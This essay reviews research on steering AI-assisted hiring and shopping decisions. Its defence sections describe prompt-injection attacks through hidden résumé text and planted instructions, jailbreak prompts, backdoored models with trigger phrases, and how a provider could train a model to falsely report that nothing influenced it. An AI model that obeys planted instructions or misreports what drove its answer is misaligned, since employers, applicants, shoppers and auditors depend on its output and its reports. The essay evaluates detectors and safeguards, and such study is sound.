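Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly. They departed from the extreme bias by only about ten percentage points, although the AI had recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI was extremely biased against white candidates, these participants were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates than without advice. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main result.

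The experiment made the AI's advice easy to accept. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse one. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded decisions in which a participant chose that person. The results therefore don't show whether people would accept a weak applicant with an inflated score. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to answer to colleagues or rejected applicants.

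Manipulation is most likely to work, however, when candidates are similar. Baxi and colleagues found that self-promotion improved rankings in such contests, and these are also the cases where a human reviewer has the least reason to overrule the AI. A reviewer would also find one reworded résumé harder to spot than racial bias, which shows up as a pattern across candidates. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* also reports that experiments on medical diagnosis and on judging emotions have produced similar findings about people's decisions.

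People do better in some other settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Unlike the participants in the Washington experiment, recruiters who searched for themselves did not start from an AI's shortlist, which may explain part of the difference.

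AI advice can also make decisions less biased. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States. It tested four errors of judgement, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number one sees) and the sunk-cost effect (continuing because of what one has already spent). Some participants saw advice automatically, some had to click for it, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce these errors, but how much depended on the design and the kind of error.

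### When people read only a summary

A reader who sees only an AI's summary is even less likely to notice a problem. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries by several language models changed the tone of the original text in 26.42% of cases, for instance from neutral to positive.

To see whether AI summaries affect decisions, researchers asked 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 60%.

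For the purchasing experiment, the researchers chose summaries that changed a review's tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that such changes are rare. The four models tested turned a negative review of an electronics product into a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. They more often made a positive review sound neutral, in 6.2% to 21.2% of cases. The experiment shows how much a change of tone can affect sales, but ordinary summaries would probably increase sales far less and might even reduce them.

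Nobody was trying to manipulate these summaries. Alessa and colleagues also found that about 10% of summaries gave extra weight to the beginning of the text, a tendency someone could exploit. If an employer's software summarises résumés in the same way, an applicant could benefit from putting the strongest qualification first. Doing so is truthful, visible and common, and it requires no access to the model.

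## How can whoever writes the prompt tilt a decision and still look neutral?

An employer who rewords a screening template changes how every application is screened, while an applicant can reword only their own. The employer can also test each version on the real system as often as it likes, and applicants rarely see the template. A shopper who copies a suggested prompt can read it, but has no other version to compare it with.

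Even a small effect is useful to the prompt's author when one template is used for many decisions. A change of wording that alters one decision in a hundred would barely help a single applicant, but in a template that screens 50,000 people it would change 500 outcomes. Human reviewers often follow biased recommendations, so they would probably let most of those outcomes stand. The wording still has to look neutral, because an instruction to favour one brand or university would reveal the author's intent to anyone who read it.

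### Tools that find a word and change it

Two research tools use attribution to steer a model, which means changing its output on purpose. The earlier one, Token Distribution Dynamics, comes from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*. A model's last layer normally predicts the word that follows the whole prompt. Feng and colleagues apply it after every token, to see how the prediction develops as the model reads. The user names a target word and an alternative, and the credit for token i is

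gᵢ − gᵢ₋₁, where gᵢ = pᵢ(target) − pᵢ(alternative)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each word after the first i tokens. For example, the method credits "those" when a model continues with "guys" instead of "guy". A second version works backwards from the end of the prompt, and the steering tests used the sum of the two.

To steer the tone of a text, the researchers took 5,000 neutral prompts and replaced the token their method ranked highest in each with "positive" or "negative". Inserting "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 48% to 87%, and inserting "positive" raised the share of positive ones from 52% to 78%. Choosing the token with gradient methods gave 84% to 85% and 70% to 75%, so the new method added only a few points. The new method also needs access to the model's internal states, and a prompt with the word "negative" inserted in it does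 not look neutral.

ConceptX, the later tool, needs only the model's answers (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*). It picks out the content words of a prompt, removes or replaces them in many combinations, and measures how close each new answer is in meaning to a target, which can be the original answer or a theme such as "woman". A word's credit is the average closeness with the word present minus the average without it.

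ConceptX did fairly well as an auditing tool. The researchers added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to 240 instructions chosen to provoke stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%.

To test steering, the researchers removed the top-ranked word. In separate tests, they measured how much the sentiment of film-review sentences changed and how often prompts written to defeat a model's safety training still succeeded. Before any edit, those prompts succeeded 46.3% of the time.

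| How the researchers chose the word | Sentiment change, Gemma 3 4B | Sentiment change, Mistral 7B | Successful attacks, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX (best version in each test) | 0.297 | 0.253 | 24.2% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

Choosing words by attribution clearly beat choosing them at random, but asking a language model which word was responsible worked even better, so a prompt author might gain little from the more elaborate tools. The sentiment test is also weak evidence of steering, because a separate classifier rated the edited sentence itself. The test mainly shows that the tools can find the emotive word in a film review, and a screening template may not contain such a word.

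### Suggested prompts that favour a brand

*LLM Whisperer* gives stronger evidence that a prompt can look neutral and still tilt the answer, and its method does not use attribution. Lin and colleagues wrote 524 ordinary requests for advice on 77 kinds of product and 11 societal topics, such as the most influential US president. They then replaced a few words in each request with synonyms from a small dictionary they had compiled. One request could produce thousands of versions, so they scored each version by

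loss = −log p(the answer begins with a target word | prompt)

and kept the one with the lowest loss. This requires the model's token probabilities but not its weights. An author without the probabilities can sample answers to each version instead, which costs more.

The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each prompt from six small open models and counted how often the opening of the answer mentioned the target. Most edits had little effect. For brands that appeared in up to half of the original answers, the average gain was between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model, but the largest gain was 78 points. In one request for advice on televisions, swapping in three synonyms raised mentions of Samsung from 31% to 84%.

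Paraphrasing the whole request produced even larger differences, with one brand of pressure cooker going from never appearing to always appearing. But those two requests also asked about different features, so the model may have been answering a partly different question. The synonym method can also make a brand appear less often, which an honest provider could use to offset a known bias.

Lin and colleagues tested whether people notice by asking 845 people in the United States to imagine shopping with a chatbot that suggests prompts. Each person saw one prompt, either original or altered, and one answer to it. The table shows how many then chose the target brand and how many recalled it as one of the recommendations.

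| Product | Chose it: original | Chose it: altered | Recalled it: original | Recalled it: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% | 57.1% | 33.8% | 80.0% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% | 22.7% | 58.6% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% | 38.0% | 58.4% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 78.2% |
| Games console | 0.0% | 11.2% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

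The increase in choices was statistically significant for four of the six products, but not for the internet provider or the laptop. Participants also rated the prompts and answers on qualities such as clarity and satisfaction. In 42 of 48 comparisons, their ratings of the original and altered versions were equivalent within a set margin. Of the other six comparisons, three favoured the altered version and one went against it, because participants found the altered request about games consoles less clear. For all six products, the altered prompt seemed no more biased towards a brand than the original.

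These are close to best-case results for a manipulator, because the researchers chose prompt pairs with especially large effects. The choices were also hypothetical. The study shows that people can miss a strong tilt, but a typical synonym swap would tilt the answer much less.

Lin and colleagues argue that the method would be profitable. They put the price of showing one online advertisement at 0.4 to 1 cent and the cost of finding an altered prompt at about 1.2 cents or less, so three extra mentions would cover it. But the average returns are small. A million uses of typical altered prompts would produce roughly 4,000 to 20,000 extra mentions, worth about $17 to $205 at those advertising prices. A chatbot's recommendation may be worth more than an advertisement, but to earn much, a provider would still need either a very popular prompt or one of the rare wordings with a large effect.

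#### Newer models

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Edits found on the open models usually transferred poorly to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the gains on one version of Llama 3 correlated strongly with those on GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.86). A provider that can test edits directly on the target chatbot doesn't need them to transfer from another model.

Mohammadi's 2026 tests show that small wording changes still affect the choices of newer open models. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues studied more obvious kinds of influence on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. Their prompts stated a belief about a topic such as abortion or geometry, then asked for a yes or no answer. Some also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the belief.

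Merely stating a belief had little effect. Depending on the model, 47% to 57% of answers agreed with the belief, and 50% would mean no effect. But the instruction about evidence worked on every model, and was followed in 59% (Claude) to 84% (Gemini) of answers. If a model has a settled view on each question, half of these instructions match the answer it would have given anyway, so Gemini must have switched sides in at least two thirds of the other cases. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference.

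A screening template could contain a similar instruction, such as "Focus on gaps in the candidate's experience" or "Focus on evidence that the candidate can do the job", and either would sound like reasonable guidance. Adas and colleagues did not test job applications, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### A sentence that attribution misses

An auditor who relies on attribution could overlook a sentence that tilts the decision. In the flight question, "You are a consumer." received only about 1% of the credit, but it lowered Gemma 4 12B's log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight by about 2.1.

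In an extreme case, a sentence might matter only when all 49 parts of the flight question are present. The Shapley value would then divide the effect equally among those 49 parts and the sentence, so the sentence would receive one fiftieth of its effect in the real prompt.

The audit can even make a tilted prompt look better than the original. Mohammadi also tried two descriptions of a budget-conscious consumer, one two sentences long and the other five.

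| Description | Probability of cheaper flight | Share of the question's credit going to prices and times | Share of all credit going to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 21.2% | – |
| "You are a consumer." | 0.562 | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| Budget-conscious, two sentences | Almost 1 | 45.8% | 12.6% |
| Budget-conscious, five sentences | Almost 1 | 42.5% | 8.1% |

Prices and travel times received more credit with every description than without one. An auditor who took a high share of credit for these attributes as a sign of a sound decision would therefore prefer any of the three tilted prompts to the one without a description. The longer description, which added the person's age, job and travel habits, affected the choice about as much as the shorter one but received less of the credit. This is only one example, but a prompt writer might be able to make a slanted instruction less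 conspicuous in an audit by surrounding it with harmless detail.

Running the prompt with and without the sentence would reveal the tilt, but the auditor needs to have access to the sentence and think to test it. A vendor that published attributions only for the résumé's words would leave its own instructions out of the report.

### Choosing a wording for its result

Prompt hacking tilts a research finding in the same way. Under the original wording, the cue "only" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. The cue had no effect when "costs" was changed to "is priced at", and in many other wordings it made the model less likely to choose that flight. A researcher could therefore report that the cue works, does nothing or backfires, and support any of these conclusions with a reasonable question.

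In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to false conclusions. They studied text annotation, in which a model sorts texts into categories and a researcher then compares groups, for example to see whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They repeated 37 annotation tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared each result with the one from human labels.

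| Wrong conclusion | Hypotheses where at least one combination of model and prompt produced it | Average rate with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that human labels don't show | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Missing a difference that they do show | 98.1% | 31.7% |
| Finding a difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 4.3% |

The middle column shows what someone could achieve by choosing the result they wanted. It overstates the effect of rewording alone, because that person could choose among all 18 models as well as the prompts, which gives at least 90 combinations per task. With only the seven best models, it was still possible to find a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and to miss a real one for 68.1%.

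The last column shows how often an honest researcher would reach a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues combine the three rates into one, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. A result counted as wrong whenever it fell on the wrong side of the usual 5% significance threshold, so some of these errors are borderline. Errors were most common near the threshold but also occurred far from it.

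The same freedom could help a company make a biased screening system look fair. If a test of the system uses model-generated labels, the company can try different models and prompts until the gap between men and women is no longer statistically significant. It could then show a regulator a genuine test result. The study didn't cover hiring audits, but hiding a real difference was the easiest of the three errors to produce.

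Human labels protected best against false positives. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed the two without correction. Two statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues also recommend pre-registration and reporting every combination tried.

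### Telling bias from honest tuning

An honest developer also tries many wordings and keeps one, and may end up with exactly the same prompt as a dishonest one, but chooses it for a different reason. When tuning a résumé-screening template, an honest developer might keep the version that agrees most often with experienced recruiters on a set of test résumés, while a dishonest one would look at who gets shortlisted and keep the version that favours a particular group.

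The final prompt can't show which of these happened, but a record of the development could. It would need to contain:

- every version the developer tried, with its date and results;
- the rule for choosing between versions, written before the results came in;
- the test cases, including some that the developer did not use for tuning;
- the reason for each change.

Suppose two versions of a template agree with the recruiters equally often, but one shortlists more graduates of a certain university. Choosing that version once is weak evidence of a deliberate tilt. But if the developer faces five such ties and picks the version that favours the university every time, chance is a poor explanation, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Detecting this pattern requires the rejected versions, which are what a company is most likely to delete.

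Records can't settle every case, because a developer can test wordings on a private account and log only the one they choose. Baumann and colleagues consider a manipulated analysis almost impossible to detect afterwards. An investigator without records could still write a few hundred equivalent versions of the prompt and compare their results with those of the prompt in use. If most versions recommend a brand in about 30% of answers and the one in use does so in 84%, the company would need to explain the difference. Honest tuning can produce such an outlier by luck, but customers would still have received a slanted recommendation.

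## Which safeguards make a decision harder to steer?

Comparing a prompt with its alternatives can expose a slanted recommendation, but only after people have received it. Other safeguards apply earlier, to the text before the model reads it, to how the system reaches a decision, or to the output before anyone relies on it. Most of them protect an organisation from outsiders, since the organisation decides whether to use them.

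### Before the model reads the text

An employer can look for hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what software extracts from the file. Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors for their study of hireEZ's résumés. The first uses simple rules to flag text, for example if it is smaller than four points or nearly the same colour as its background, and asks a language model about only the flagged passages. The second gives a model images of the pages and the extracted text, and asks which text is missing from the images.

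| | Rules, then a language model | Page images against extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés flagged, out of 62,029 | 793 | 602 |
| Flags that were genuine attempts (estimate) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 s | 24.82 s |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

The cheaper detector also found more genuine attempts, about 683 compared with 558. Its false alarms included decorative text in the background colour and watermark fragments left by file converters. The model in the other detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. hireEZ now uses both detectors.

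Detectors that read only the extracted text did badly. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text. Most applicants who hide text add skills rather than instructions, and a list of skills looks normal in a résumé. Both hireEZ detectors had already caught all 100 cases, so the test can't measure how much better those detectors are.

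Such a comparison can fail if the extraction software and the screening model read the file differently. *PhantomLint* (2025) gives the example of hidden PDF layers, which the common tool pdftotext ignores but ChatGPT could read. It also describes fonts that display one character in place of another, so the page and the extracted text differ even though nothing is invisible.

Another approach is to separate the résumé from the instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) places the résumé between two markers, deletes any copies of those markers from the résumé, and tells the model that everything between them is material to assess. In a test with 72 synthetic attacks, filters that removed hidden text and suspicious phrases still let 16.7% succeed, while the markers alone stopped them all. But the screener was a simple program written to ignore instructions between the markers, so its design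 guaranteed the perfect result. Barach acknowledges that real models follow such markers only partially.

In the same test, Barach's detector caught every attack that used concealment, whatever its wording. It missed only four attacks, all in plain view, so avoiding detection meant leaving the attack where a recruiter could notice it. This trade-off doesn't affect an applicant who chooses between two ordinary phrases, because neither looks suspicious.

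An employer can reduce the effect of word choice by extracting the facts from each résumé into fixed fields, such as job titles, dates and skills, and scoring only those. "Built" and "developed" might then lead to the same entry. An invented skill would still count, perhaps for more than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants who add hidden text mostly list skills rather than instructions because many systems match keywords in extracted fields, where an instruction would have no effect. Wording could still affect the result if a language model does the extraction, and anything that doesn't fit a field is lost.

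Rewriting every text in neutral language keeps more of the content. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on a language model that ranked ten products or web pages at a time. The attackers added either a made-up analysis that recommended their product or a fake customer review. In a subset of the tests, 105 attacks moved a product into the top three. Paraphrasing every listing blocked 98 of them, and cutting every listing to 500 characters blocked 104.

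Both safeguards also hurt honest sellers. Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three, and cutting listings short pushed out 4.5%. Paraphrasing also needs one model call per listing, while cutting needs none. Cutting probably worked so well because the attackers had put their text after the original description. A seller could easily put it first instead.

Yu and colleagues also tested milder rewrites, such as adding invented quotations or statistics. Of the 51 that got a product into the top three, paraphrasing blocked 35. But it also removed 30 of the 44 products that had reached the top three through legitimate improvements in style. Removing them is a benefit if the ranking should depend only on the product, but it reduces the reward for describing a product clearly.

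### While the model decides

An employer can vary its own screening prompt and leave the applicant's text unchanged. In an invented example, a résumé scores 70 under each of four wordings of the prompt, and the employer shortlists anyone who scores 75 or more. The table shows how much two edits change the score.

| Wording of the prompt | Replace "built" with "developed" | Add an invented qualification |
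|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +9 |
| 2 | −3 | +8 |
| 3 | +2 | +10 |
| 4 | +1 | +9 |
| Average | +2 | +9 |

If the employer used only the first wording, either edit would get the applicant shortlisted. If the employer averaged the scores from all four wordings, changing the verb would give 72, which is too low, but inventing the qualification would give 79, which is still enough to be shortlisted.

The effect of an edit under wording j can be written as μ + εⱼ, where μ is its average effect over all reasonable wordings and εⱼ is the part specific to that wording. With m wordings, the average effect is

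μ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ) / m

If the specific parts are independent and have standard deviation σ, their average over m wordings has standard deviation σ/√m. Using four wordings halves the standard deviation and using 100 reduces it to a tenth, but averaging doesn't reduce μ. Averaging therefore helps against edits that exploit details of one prompt. It would probably help with the cue "only" in the flight question, which raised the probability in some wordings and lowered it in others. It would help less against rewritten abstracts, because those that still worked with a new reviewer or prompt kept most of their effect.

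Averaging an AI's answers over many wordings or several models does not remove preferences that those wordings and models share. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from four companies to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, presenting each pair in both orders and with 50 similar wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, a bias that asking in both orders cancels out. But all five models preferred the larger of two numbers, choosing it 70% to 79% of the time, and the name that was more common among babies born in 2020, choosing it 65% to 75% of the time. The questions had no right answer, so such preferences may matter less when one candidate is clearly better qualified.

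Averaging over four wordings in both orders takes eight runs instead of one. An employer could save money by doing this only for applicants near the threshold, where a small change can alter the decision.

The employer can also use the differences as a warning. If changing a name, a line break or a synonym changes the result, a person should review the application. Automated safeguards need the same test. When Yu and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for their own detector, it gave the same verdict all five times for only 71.7% of 180 listings.

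A stable result may still have been manipulated. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied models that an attacker had secretly trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One existing method they tested, BBCaL, looks for suspicious patterns in how a model's answer responds to edits. It often missed more than 99% of these attacks, partly because its coarse scores led it to flag almost nothing at the strict threshold used in the comparison.

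### Tracing an output to its source

After a suspicious result, an investigator can use attribution to find the passage that caused it. Shapley values are slow for long documents, so Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, narrow down the passages with a search. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the passages into ten groups of 20.
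2. Measure how much each group contributes to the probability of the output.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores.
4. Split each of them in half and repeat until five single passages remain.

TracLLM takes five or six rounds. It scores each group of passages by testing the group alone, by its leave-one-out effect and by an estimated Shapley value, then uses the highest of the three scores. The Shapley estimate averages only the largest 20% of the changes, because a passage may matter in only a few combinations.

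*AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. It scores each passage by the five tokens in it that receive the most attention from the output. When several passages push the model toward the same output, the attention is split between them and each scores lower. *AttnTrace* therefore repeats the scoring on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

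The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of tests, they planted an instruction five times in documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. In another, they planted false documents in a database from which the model retrieved 50 texts per question. Each method selected five passages.

| | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted instructions** | | |
| Named passages that were planted | 94–98% | 96–99% |
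| Planted passages that the method named | 77–84% | 78–85% |
| Time per output | 359–645 s | 19–44 s |
| **False documents** | | |
| Named passages that were planted | 78–89% | 89–96% |
| Time per output | 96–144 s | 6–9 s |

Only 17% to 21% of the passages leave-one-out identified here contained planted instructions, because removing one copy changes little when four others remain. Testing each passage alone was about as accurate as TracLLM on the planted instructions and took only four to five seconds. TracLLM's extra computation helps when two passages produce the output together. In a test of this with GPT-4o mini, TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, compared with 14% for testing each passage alone.

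Removing the passages that TracLLM identified reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 77–96% to at most 3%. In another test, DataSentinel flagged every long document. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

AttnTrace needs access to a model's internals, but an investigator can use an open model as a stand-in. With Llama 3.1 8B, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper that GPT-4o mini had reviewed. The researchers also tried to defeat the method by optimising a planted text to change the answer while attracting little attention. AttnTrace still identified the text in every case where the attack succeeded.

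These tests all had a planted passage to find. In a reworded résumé, the most influential passage would probably be the applicant's account of their experience, which should influence the score. Attribution would direct the recruiter to that passage but wouldn't show whether its wording was honest. Both methods also attribute the output only to the supplied documents and treat the instruction as fixed, so neither would identify a slanted template.

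### Detecting persuasion in product listings

SCI-Defense looks for attempts to persuade the model. A language model rates each listing from 0 to 1 on five techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story or argument that leads to a recommendation. The detector's score is the larger of two numbers, a weighted average of the ratings and b(m), which depends on the highest rating, m:

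b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

A listing moves to the bottom of the ranking if its score, b, is 0.55 or more. A highest rating of 0.7 gives a b of 0.53, which is too low to move the listing, but a rating of 0.8 gives 0.59. One strong technique is therefore enough to flag a listing, and the platform can tell the seller which technique it was. Two further checks test for unnatural text and exaggerated relevance.

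Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,152 attacks and 5,754 honest texts. It caught 89.6% of the made-up analyses and 96.2% of the fake reviews, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. In the subset where they also tested paraphrasing, the detector blocked 104 of the 105 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and pushed only 0.6% of honest products out of the top three. Like paraphrasing, it requires one model call per listing.

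Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can wrongly flag many honest sellers. If 100 of 10,000 listings contained such attacks, the detector would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 119 honest listings, so more than half the flags would be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the flags and that sellers be able to appeal.

The attacks were also unusually long. Flagging texts of more than 3,437 characters caught 87% of the analyses and 80% of the reviews, at a similar false-alarm rate. Attacks that Yu and colleagues shortened to the length of honest descriptions got a product into the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. With the detector in use, the shortened attacks still succeeded in 15% to 19% of cases. The detector could distinguish them from honest texts better than chance, but most of the shortened attacks scored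 below its threshold.

SCI-Defense performed worse on web pages, where it caught 50% of the analyses and 77% of the reviews. It also missed almost all edits that influenced the ranking without making an argument, catching 2.7% of listings with invented statistics, 2.1% of those rewritten to sound confident, and one of 120 that listed every possible use of the product. These edits had much smaller effects on the ranking, but they are closer to what a seller might do after learning which words matter. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses SCI-Defense.

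### Checking the model's explanation

A model can also explain its decision, which gives a reviewer something to check. Liu and Zou asked classifiers for a label and a short reason, then measured how closely the words of the reason matched the input, a measure they called Groundedness Drift. They flagged a decision if the match was unusually poor compared with ordinary inputs given the same label. They tested 40 combinations of model, task and attack, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In 37 of them, fewer than 2% of attacks got through.

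The check became much weaker when the attacker also trained the model to give convincing reasons. In tests on sorting news articles by topic, 69% to 92% of attacks got through, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A more thorough check asked the model to quote its evidence, then tested whether the quotes alone led to the same answer. With this check, 46% to 63% of attacks got through. Liu and Zou conclude that it can help decide which cases people should review, but is too weak to block attacks automatically.

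An applicant can't train the employer's model but can supply plausible text for it to quote. If an applicant invents a qualification, the model could quote it to justify a high score, and the explanation would accurately reflect the application even though the qualification is false. A software supplier that controls both the model and the prompt could shape the explanations more directly.

Asking a model which passages it used is also unreliable. In the TracLLM tests, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the sources of its answers. When they planted false texts, 77% to 88% of the passages it named were planted, but this share fell to between 37% and 55% when the texts also included an instruction not to cite them.

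Models often mispredict how an edit to a prompt would affect their answers, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports that adding misleading text to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. Training improved such predictions in three families of open models but did not consistently give the models special insight into their own workings.

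#### Training models to report what influenced them

CREDIT, a method from October 2026, trains a model to report whether something in the prompt changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask a question once with a suggested answer, then four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when it is included and at most once when it is left out. It counts as not influential if the model gives the same answer at least three times without it. These labels are in effect leave-one-out results for a whole piece of information. The researchers then train the model to end its answer by naming the influence or writing "none".

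Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 in balanced accuracy when reporting whether users' suggestions had influenced their answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model correctly reports an influence and how often it correctly reports none, so random guessing gives 0.50. Nine of the models reported at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini reported 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

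The table shows the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B before and after training.

| Where the suggested answer appeared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Output of a software tool | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Claim of expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.63 |

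The trained model still failed to report 14% of the users' suggestions that influenced it, and wrongly reported 14% of those that didn't. Training barely improved its reporting of notes in the system prompt, where an employer or chatbot provider would put a slanted instruction. The training examples did not include such notes, so more varied training might help. The tests also used factual questions with short answers and defined influence as a change of answer, so they don't show whether a model could report that a choice of verb had raised a score by eight points.

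Zhou and colleagues warn that a reader might take "none" as proof of independence, so for important decisions they recommend also rerunning the model without each piece of information in turn. They released their labels for research use only because someone could use them to train a model to hide what influenced it. For example, a dishonest provider could train a model to write "none" whenever the provider's instruction had changed the answer. An audit that relied on the model's statement would miss the influence, but running the model without the instruction would still reveal it.

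### Rules for the people who run the system

Technical safeguards can flag honest people, and whoever runs the system can switch the safeguards off. Organisations therefore also need rules about who may change a prompt, what records to keep and who reviews the results.

With pre-registration, an employer would record the template, the passing score and the edits that should make no difference before any applications arrive. Mohammadi recommends similar steps for research, as do Baumann and colleagues, but their experiments measured the problem and did not test this remedy. Yu and colleagues give a small example of how pre-registration helps. Before testing nine ways of rewriting listings, they wrote down which ones they expected SCI-Defense to catch, including confident-sounding rewrites and invented statistics. The detector missed nearly all of these, and readers could see that the prediction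 had failed because it was on record. Even with pre-registration, an employer could still test templates privately before registering one.

Logs let an auditor repeat a decision, with or without a suspicious sentence in the prompt. They would need to include the original file, the text the model received, the full prompt, the model version, the output and what the reviewer did. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) recommends keeping both the original and the cleaned version of each résumé, and monitoring how many suitable candidates the system rejects because of the defences. However, the employer then has to store and protect more personal data.

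A person should review flagged applications before the employer rejects anyone. If hireEZ's cheaper detector flagged 1,000 applicants, about 140 of them would have done nothing wrong. Barach recommends showing reviewers the evidence for each flag, but did not test whether this leads to better decisions. In the University of Washington experiment, people largely followed even extremely biased recommendations, which suggests that review can fail. Recruiters on a real platform chose more fairly when they did their own searches, which is some reason to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's score.

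Reviewing only rejections also misses successful manipulation, because the person with the inflated score is accepted and the candidate who lost the place may have an accurate score. Randomly checking accepted applicants would cover these cases, for example by asking for evidence of the qualifications that raised their scores most.

Sanctions may already discourage hidden text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its use in résumés fell after 2024 because employers had become more alert and applicants feared the consequences. Their data can't confirm this, because applicants may instead have concluded that the trick didn't work. A penalty on prompt authors for missing records would be easier to enforce than one that required proof of intent.

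## Does hiding what drives a decision prevent gaming?

An employer that has measured which phrases its screening system rewards must decide whom to tell. Keeping the results secret can deter some applicants from tailoring their résumés to the system, but people also learn what it rewards from past decisions, and qualified applicants who guess wrong may lose out. This section covers results for one system in use, such as a ranking of the phrases in a résumé by their effect on its decision.

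### When an edit is worth making

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. A decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person facing rejection makes the change if it costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their home, because that number closely correlates with success at school. Parents who knew the rule could buy an attic full of unread books.

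An attribution can show people which change to make. In an invented example, an employer will reject a résumé as it stands but would accept it if the applicant added a particular one of ten plausible phrases. Each added phrase lowers the applicant's payoff by 0.5, counting the effort and the risk of embarrassment at interview, and the applicant can apply only once.

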